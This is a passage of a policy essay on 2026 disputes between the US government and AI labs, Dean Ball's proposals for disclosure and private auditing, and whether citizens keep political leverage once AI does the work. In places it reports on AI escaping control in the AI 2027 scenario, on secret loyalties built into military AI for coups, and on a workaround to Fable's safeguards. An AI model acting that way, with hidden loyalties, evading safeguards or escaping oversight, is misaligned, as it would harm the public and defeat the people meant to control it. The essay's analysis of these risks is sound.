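Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and that they had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

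On September 25 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation, which is based on a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

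Lin's ruling remains in effect, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample. Legal forecasts about this dispute have also been wrong before. In March, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation "political theater".

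The dispute passes the test of court review, since two courts examined the government's reasons and one rejected them. It does worse on the other three tests. The statutes are public and general, but Anthropic could hardly have predicted from them that a restriction it had openly negotiated would count as a supply chain risk. On whether the law binds officials, Anthropic argues in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that one of the statutes requires the government to use the least restrictive means. Ball had named several milder options. Anthropic also argues in its petition for rehearing that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

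The clearest failure concerns the freedom to refuse. When Anthropic turned down new terms, Hegseth threatened its whole business. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a future secretary could designate any contractor whose product comes with limits, as long as a judge finds the secretary's fears reasonable.

### The June executive order

Three months later the government intervened in the sale of AI to the public. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

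In his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

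The think tank CSIS took the disclaimer at face value, and its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes an administration with little desire to regulate a booming industry. Ball called the order a disguised licensing regime, and within a month he thought events had confirmed his view.

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public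 models could find the same flaws without a workaround.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The same day, June 26, Ball published *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional, which argued that companies now needed a licence and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get one. He was ten days from starting work at OpenAI, so his future employer had a direct interest in the complaint.

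Legally, the order did not cause either restriction. Officials stopped Fable with export controls, which are older powers over technology that might reach foreigners. Section 5 of the order leaves those powers in place. The voluntary framework was not due until August 1. But Ball was right about the practical effect, because although section 3(c) bars officials from treating the order as a licensing law, they can still block a release by other means.

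Ball's forecast was less accurate. He expected the government to refuse every request for general release until it had a safety standard it trusted. Instead, it lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, before the framework was due. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* describes the GPT-5.6 release as the first to wait for government approval.

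Anthropic negotiated Fable's return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including work to detect and address security problems, DW reported. On X, Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies cannot look up what "alignment" requires and comply in advance, as they could with the kind of rule Hayek described.

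The June restrictions therefore fail the test of publication. Officials have a good reason to keep some of the benchmark secret, since attackers could learn from it and companies could train their models to pass. But the government could still publish what the benchmark covers and the pass mark, as schools do for exams. The order also contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, as the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out.

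The officials who run the system face few legal constraints. Under Section 5(c), nobody has a right to enforce the order in court, and the main export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary review of agency action. A company that agrees to a request has even weaker grounds to sue. OpenAI called its own delay voluntary, but it agreed while Fable was still off the market and had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

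### Ball's remedy

According to Ball, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, probably the best-known accelerationist, blamed the June crackdown on the people who had warned about AI's dangers. The charge has some merit, because officials who believe a product could cause a catastrophe will look for a way to stop it. Ball replied that the government was responding to the models' abilities, and that people had issued the warnings so that it would not overreact later. Some officials had ignored those warnings, and a draft executive order that leaked seven months before the crackdown called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion".

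Ball's argument is stronger. Without a warning to the government, the models could still have found software flaws, and officials would have been even less prepared when they found out. They were already badly prepared. Ball writes that senior officials fired the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days, and that much of its staff was reportedly under a stop-work order during the crisis. He compares the industry's mood to that of cryptocurrency companies under Biden, when even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable power.

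He would start by regulating the companies that build frontier models rather than individual models. Companies produce many models, and a legal threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date because engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Some dangers also arise inside a company before it releases anything. If models eventually learn while in use, each customer's copy may change by the hour, and no regulator could approve every version.

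The break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later supported Ball's point about internal use, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But his point about falling costs also counts against him. If an ability that only a very large company can afford today becomes cheap in 18 months, a small company that the law doesn't cover will soon have it. Regulating companies works best for the newest dangers, and older ones need defences that don't depend on who built the model.

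The next step is disclosure. New York and Illinois have joined California in requiring frontier labs to publish their safety protocols, and Ball would make this a federal duty. He accepts the criticism that companies would be writing their own rules, but answers that nobody yet knows what an excellent protocol looks like and that the labs are best placed to find out. He hopes experience will produce common standards, which private bodies or a government agency could then write down. Until then, his system would satisfy only half of the first test, because the rules would be public but each company would have its own.

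### Private auditors

Ball wants outsiders to check whether AI companies keep their published promises. A federal agency or council would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to inspect each lab's conduct, including its use of AI to build better AI. Individual auditors might specialise in areas such as hacking or biology. Ball prefers private bodies because they can pay more than the civil service, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous audits run partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than a US government agency.

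Congress could make certification compulsory, give certified labs some protection from lawsuits, or let agencies buy only from certified labs. Ball thinks that even without these measures, a lab without a certificate would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, objects to this whole approach. Its *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) argued that audits can entrench the industry's power and distract from structural remedies. The backing for Ball's plan gives this worry some weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hinted at support for the broad idea, and companies rarely welcome a regulator they expect to hurt them. Ball is also affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea.

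Capture could happen without bribery. If labs choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor loses customers to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to make audits more accurate in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut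 their pollution.

Smoke is much easier to measure than an AI lab's internal governance, so the same rules may work less well for AI labs. Still, Ball's proposal would be much stronger if the government assigned the auditors and paid them from a levy on the labs. This would not address AI Now's larger complaint, because even an honest audit doesn't make a very powerful company less powerful. It would also leave officials with some discretion. A president who wanted to hurt a lab could pressure the agency that licenses its auditor, so the licensing criteria would have to be public and open to challenge in court.

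### Broad access and the power to stop training

The last part of Ball's remedy is to let the public use frontier models. Companies recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, and no company would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. Ball also argues that developers cannot work out good safeguards without seeing how large numbers of people use a model. His political argument, the most relevant one here, is that if only a few organisations have the best AI, they will probably be the ones that already hold power, including the federal government.

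In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would let government block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Government could then act before a dangerous model is ready for release, by which time its developer may already have been using it for months. Ball's auditors could report that a lab had broken its own safety plan, but would have little to report if the plan itself allowed something reckless.

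Amodei is right that disclosure and auditing leave this gap. Whether to fill it with a power to block training depends on how officials would use that power, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a reason for caution. In its statement on Fable, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law on training could meet that standard if it set out the grounds for a block in advance, required officials to give written reasons and guaranteed a quick appeal. It would also have to stop officials from using a block to win an unrelated dispute, such as one over a military contract.

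Some writers would give the government a much larger role. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the U.S. government would take charge of building superintelligence, in an effort like the Manhattan Project. He thought no private company should control such a weapon.

Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that join them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case that year in the *Washington Post*, where he described a choice between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one.

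A free country has good reason to fear a dictatorship building the most powerful AI first. But a democracy's lead protects its own citizens only if its government obeys the law, and Ball warns in "Clawed" against equating democratic control with government control. Aschenbrenner's project would make that distinction hardest to maintain, because it would leave the government's critics with no independent lab to turn to.

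Ball's plan needs an act of Congress. He saw a promising start in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Any such act will probably reopen the fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley attacked the moratorium as a favour to big technology companies.

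## Whether citizens keep their power when AI does the work

Ball's remedy relies on Congress and the courts to restrain officials, and on voters to restrain Congress. Citizens also have leverage beyond their votes, because a state needs their work, taxes, military service and cooperation, and a ruler who mistreats too many of them becomes poorer and weaker. Ball cites David Hume's observation that rulers have nothing but popular opinion to support them. He warns that people could lose this leverage even while they go on voting.

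History gives the idea some support. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. In their account, poor relief would not have calmed the crowds for long because the rich could withdraw it once the danger had passed, while the vote was much harder to take back.

Being needed gives people leverage only if they are free to refuse. After the Black Death, lords all over Europe were desperate for labour, but only western peasants could credibly leave. Peasants in much of western Europe won better terms, while lords in the east eventually tied theirs to the land.

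### How people might stop being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no ruler plots to take it and no AI rebels. They think economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because all three needed people to run them. If companies replace workers with AI, those workers have less money to spend, so companies make less of what they want. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, ideas that don't benefit people can spread. A state that gets its taxes from AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing has less reason to listen to its citizens.

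Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but a state funded by taxes on automated companies would reduce its own income by doing so. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying. This account is least convincing about elections. A majority who had lost their wages would have strong reason to vote for heavy taxes on AI, and companies would still have human shareholders, managers and whistleblowers. For citizens to lose their power, politics would have to fail too, and it is not obvious that this would happen gradually.

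In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the motives of the powerful. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then automate upwards until they need almost no senior staff either. Governments and companies would earn their money from AI and gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy. They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of some states to neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil.

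Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster loss of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A coup normally needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The soldiers did not, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law.

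Obedient machines would have cleared the chamber, and Davidson and colleagues think a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Alternatively, a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys, or a small group could keep the best models for planning and hacking to itself. They recommend models that refuse to help with coups, as law-following AI would, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of powerful models. The last recommendation lends some support to Ball's case for broad access to frontier models.

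*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, illustrates how few people might be in charge. In it, a committee of company executives and government officials oversees America's most capable AI. In one ending, the AI escapes their control and kills almost everyone. In the other, people keep control of the AI, but the committee holds most of that control.

A coup of this kind needs AI to replace only soldiers and key officials, so it could happen long before the economy stops needing most people's work. Hammond expects governments to weaken, which would give them another reason to want obedient machines.

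### Oil states and Norway

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many of those states had been undemocratic before they found oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appears in the data from the 1970s on, when governments took most of the profits from foreign oil companies.

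If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. They go first to private companies, and the American government is still far from relying on them for revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes raised about 84 percent of federal revenue, while the corporate income tax raised about 11 percent. A government that owned the labs, as it might under Aschenbrenner's project, would resemble an oil state much more closely than one that taxed them.

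Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when it found large oil reserves in 1969. The state taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025. Governments try to limit what they spend from the fund to its expected return of about 3 percent a year, which is about $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

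Norway's success suggests that a country should build strong institutions before the windfall arrives, and Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can prevent the resource curse. But Norway's government still needed its citizens' work. Oil money pays for roughly a quarter of its budget, and most of the rest comes from people who work and pay tax. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a great deal of unearned money, but no country has experienced human work losing most of its value, so Norway's example can't tell us what happens then.

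The comparison to oil states may even be too optimistic. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear their anger. A ruler with automated police would have less reason to fear it. AI might make everything so cheap that even a slightly kind ruler would keep people comfortable, but classical liberals would not call those people free, since the ruler could change his mind.

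### Who chooses the technology?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people can choose how technology affects workers. New machines raise wages when they give workers new tasks and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Workers in early industrial Britain often had neither the new tasks nor the power. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12 percent. Wages grew faster later, when new industries needed more skills and workers gained unions and votes.

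Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to encourage AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Taxes are one way to do this. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent, so a company could save money by automating a job that a person did just as well. A classical liberal can easily support removing this tax advantage, since officials would stop favouring automation. Letting officials decide which inventions are useful to workers is much harder to defend, because it would give them the discretion that Hayek feared.

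In "On Technological Destiny", Ball argued that no "we" decides where technology goes, because no single mind governs the world, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary. "History does not unfold by show of hands," he wrote. He is right to warn against talking about humanity as if it made decisions as a single body, but countries do make collective decisions about technology, sometimes together. In 1987, for example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Ball's present job also makes sense only if people can shape the outcome.

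In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much decision-making power AI should have. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that rival executives objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) points out that Amodei separated the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making.

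The theory of leverage implies that the question of who does the work is hard to separate from the question of who governs, since people who no longer do the work may lose the power to insist on governing. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a related objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build a general substitute for human labour at all. He also points out that Amodei has said joint oversight by democratic governments would take years to arrange, but has written that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as 2027.

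Lovely is right that nobody voted on advanced AI, but nobody voted on the steam engine or the internet either, and classical liberals are glad that inventors don't need a majority's permission. His objection is stronger when it concerns citizens' political power. New looms took away weavers' income but didn't threaten their ability to resist the state. If AI would take away citizens' means of restraining their rulers, they have a claim to be asked first.

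The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would consult citizens through an assembly whose members represent humanity's diversity and are independent of both governments and frontier labs. Such an assembly might well reach wiser decisions than the labs would. But because it would be independent of governments, it would have no police, budget or courts of its own, and a lab could ignore a decision it disliked unless a government enforced it.

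### "The Silent Consensus"

Ball shares much of the worry about citizens' leverage. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that national output will probably be much higher in 2040, but that growth has tended to improve people's lives because capital and labour were in balance. He thinks this balance depended on technology and that AI could upset it. He was also concerned about imbalances of power if AI companies become worth $50 trillion, which is well above the American economy's annual output.

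He also described a possible result in which AI does most of the thinking, a few politicians fight strange battles at the top, and the owners of AI companies grow very rich. Some other people live off legal bottlenecks, such as a rule that only a human lawyer may appear in court. Everyone else does things for one another, perhaps home care, religious practice or sex work, in something like a gift economy. In a September conversation with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, Ball suggested that dealing with another person might become a luxury.

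In the Harvard lecture that became *The Silent Consensus*, Ball attacked the belief that machines will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. He said that people in the AI industry largely expect this because machines will be better at it, though they don't agree that it would be good. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson. He thinks the industry has ambitious ideas about technology but no positive vision of the institutions people will live under.

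His main evidence is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the technology expected. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point against confident forecasts, and jobs have outlasted many predictions of their end, but it is weaker evidence about whether citizens will keep their leverage. In Ball's own gift economy, almost everyone might be busy while the state funded itself by taxing data centres. A coup by automated soldiers could also happen at full employment.

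A year earlier, Ball (2025) had sketched part of a positive vision in *The Future and Its Friends*. He wrote that institutions consist of people, their habits and their rules, and that they depend on what technology makes easy or hard. He compared today's science to a baker who tries to make a thousand cakes a day by buying a thousand home ovens instead of building a factory. He imagined science in which machines run millions of experiments at once while people choose the questions and the daring projects. On this view, people who no longer do the work keep control by deciding what it is for.

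In principles published in August 2026, Ball argues that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing the world, even if they come to look alien. Law should favour individuals and small organisations over concentrated power. When an AI system seriously affects other people's safety or property, it must be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest, and compares this to the way America's founders set ambition against ambition.

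Competition would make these principles harder to keep. Suppose a lender uses AI to decide loan applications and pays a person $5 to check each decision. If the AI makes one serious mistake per 1,000 decisions and the checker always catches it, the lender spends $5,000 to prevent one mistake. Checking saves money only if a mistake would cost the lender more than that. When the AI improves to one mistake in 100,000 decisions, a mistake has to cost more than $500,000. A lender that still pays checkers on principle will then charge more than rivals that don't.

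Ball's rule about responsibility would give lenders a reason to keep people involved while AI still makes costly mistakes, because lenders would have to pay for the damage. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, a company worried about lawsuits would remove them. Delegation to AI is already growing fast in work it does well. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of its code by September. People still ran the company, as Ball hopes they will, but they had less and less of its work to do.

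A law could require organisations to keep people at the top, whatever the cost. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, already requires every corporate director to be a natural person. Such a rule may have little effect if the directors approve whatever the AI recommends. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball himself predicted that people would want to keep "at least the illusion of human control" over organisations, but an illusion would not give citizens any leverage.

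Ball's position is stronger for government than for business. Courts don't lose customers to faster rivals, so a country can keep human judges, juries and police commanders if it accepts some delay. Armies do have rivals, and Wiblin suggested that generals might have to hand decisions to AI to keep up with an enemy's speed. Ball replied that armies have the opposite problem and can barely use the AI they have. He thought it would take 15 or 20 years to connect their equipment. That would give a democracy time to write rules about who may command automated forces, but the rules would be no easier to keep in a war.

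### Machines that run the state

Ball would let AI do some of the state's current work. As a classical liberal, he is intrigued by the possibility that AI will one day "conduct enough of the core functions of the state" to allow new kinds of civilisation, in a passage quoted in Compact. He said on 80,000 Hours that the first federal government had about 1,000 employees, and that the ideal state after human-level AI might look much more like that one. Machines would do the technical work, such as deciding what equipment to buy, while politicians made political decisions, such as whether to enter a war and how to end it.

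Ball's ideal state would appeal to people frustrated by slow permits, but a state with few employees is not necessarily a limited one. The early federal government was weak partly because it had so few people, whereas an automated government of the same size could inspect every tax return and watch every street. It would also have only 1,000 people who could refuse an illegal order. This makes it unusually vulnerable to the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, unless its AI systems obey the law more strictly than its leaders do.

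The line between technical and political decisions is also hard to draw. Robodebt began as a technical question of how to calculate people's fortnightly income, and the answer decided who owed the government money. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even AI with human-level general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy that runs entirely without people. Woody Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI wears away the transparency, cooperation and accountability on which institutions such as the rule of law depend, and they predict that institutions will dissolve unless rules restrain AI. That prediction seems too strong, since a court could use AI to translate testimony or find precedents and still give its reasons in public.

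Compact took Ball's speculation as evidence of a crisis in classical liberalism. Classical liberals want the state to leave companies alone because they think intervention leads towards tyranny. But AI industry leaders say their products may create a permanent underclass, and many of them, influenced by Bostrom, believe they are building the means of world government. Bostrom calls this a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If they are right, a government that leaves them alone allows the top-down remaking of the world that classical liberals oppose.

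Ball answered that he does not think one AI project is likely to pull so far ahead of the others that it can dominate the world (a "singleton"), and Compact added his clarification to the article. He is probably right, but citizens can lose their leverage without a world government. If two hundred separate states each automated their armies and tax offices, the existence of the other 199 would help a state's people only if they could move to one that still needed them or treated them well.

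The Industrial Revolution, Ball's preferred precedent, has a similar weakness. Most people eventually gained from it partly because it made them more necessary. Factories brought workers together where a strike could stop production, and industrial states needed millions of them as soldiers. Workers could use that power to demand higher wages and the vote. If AI makes workers and soldiers less necessary, most people cannot count on similar gains.

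Ball himself has mentioned a less comforting precedent, the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. On 80,000 Hours he said he was rather persuaded, though scholars dispute it, that farming made people worse off, judging by their nutrition, bone density and height. Landowners gained power over those who worked the land, even though they still needed people to bring in the harvest, and it took a very long time for the arrangement to benefit the workers.
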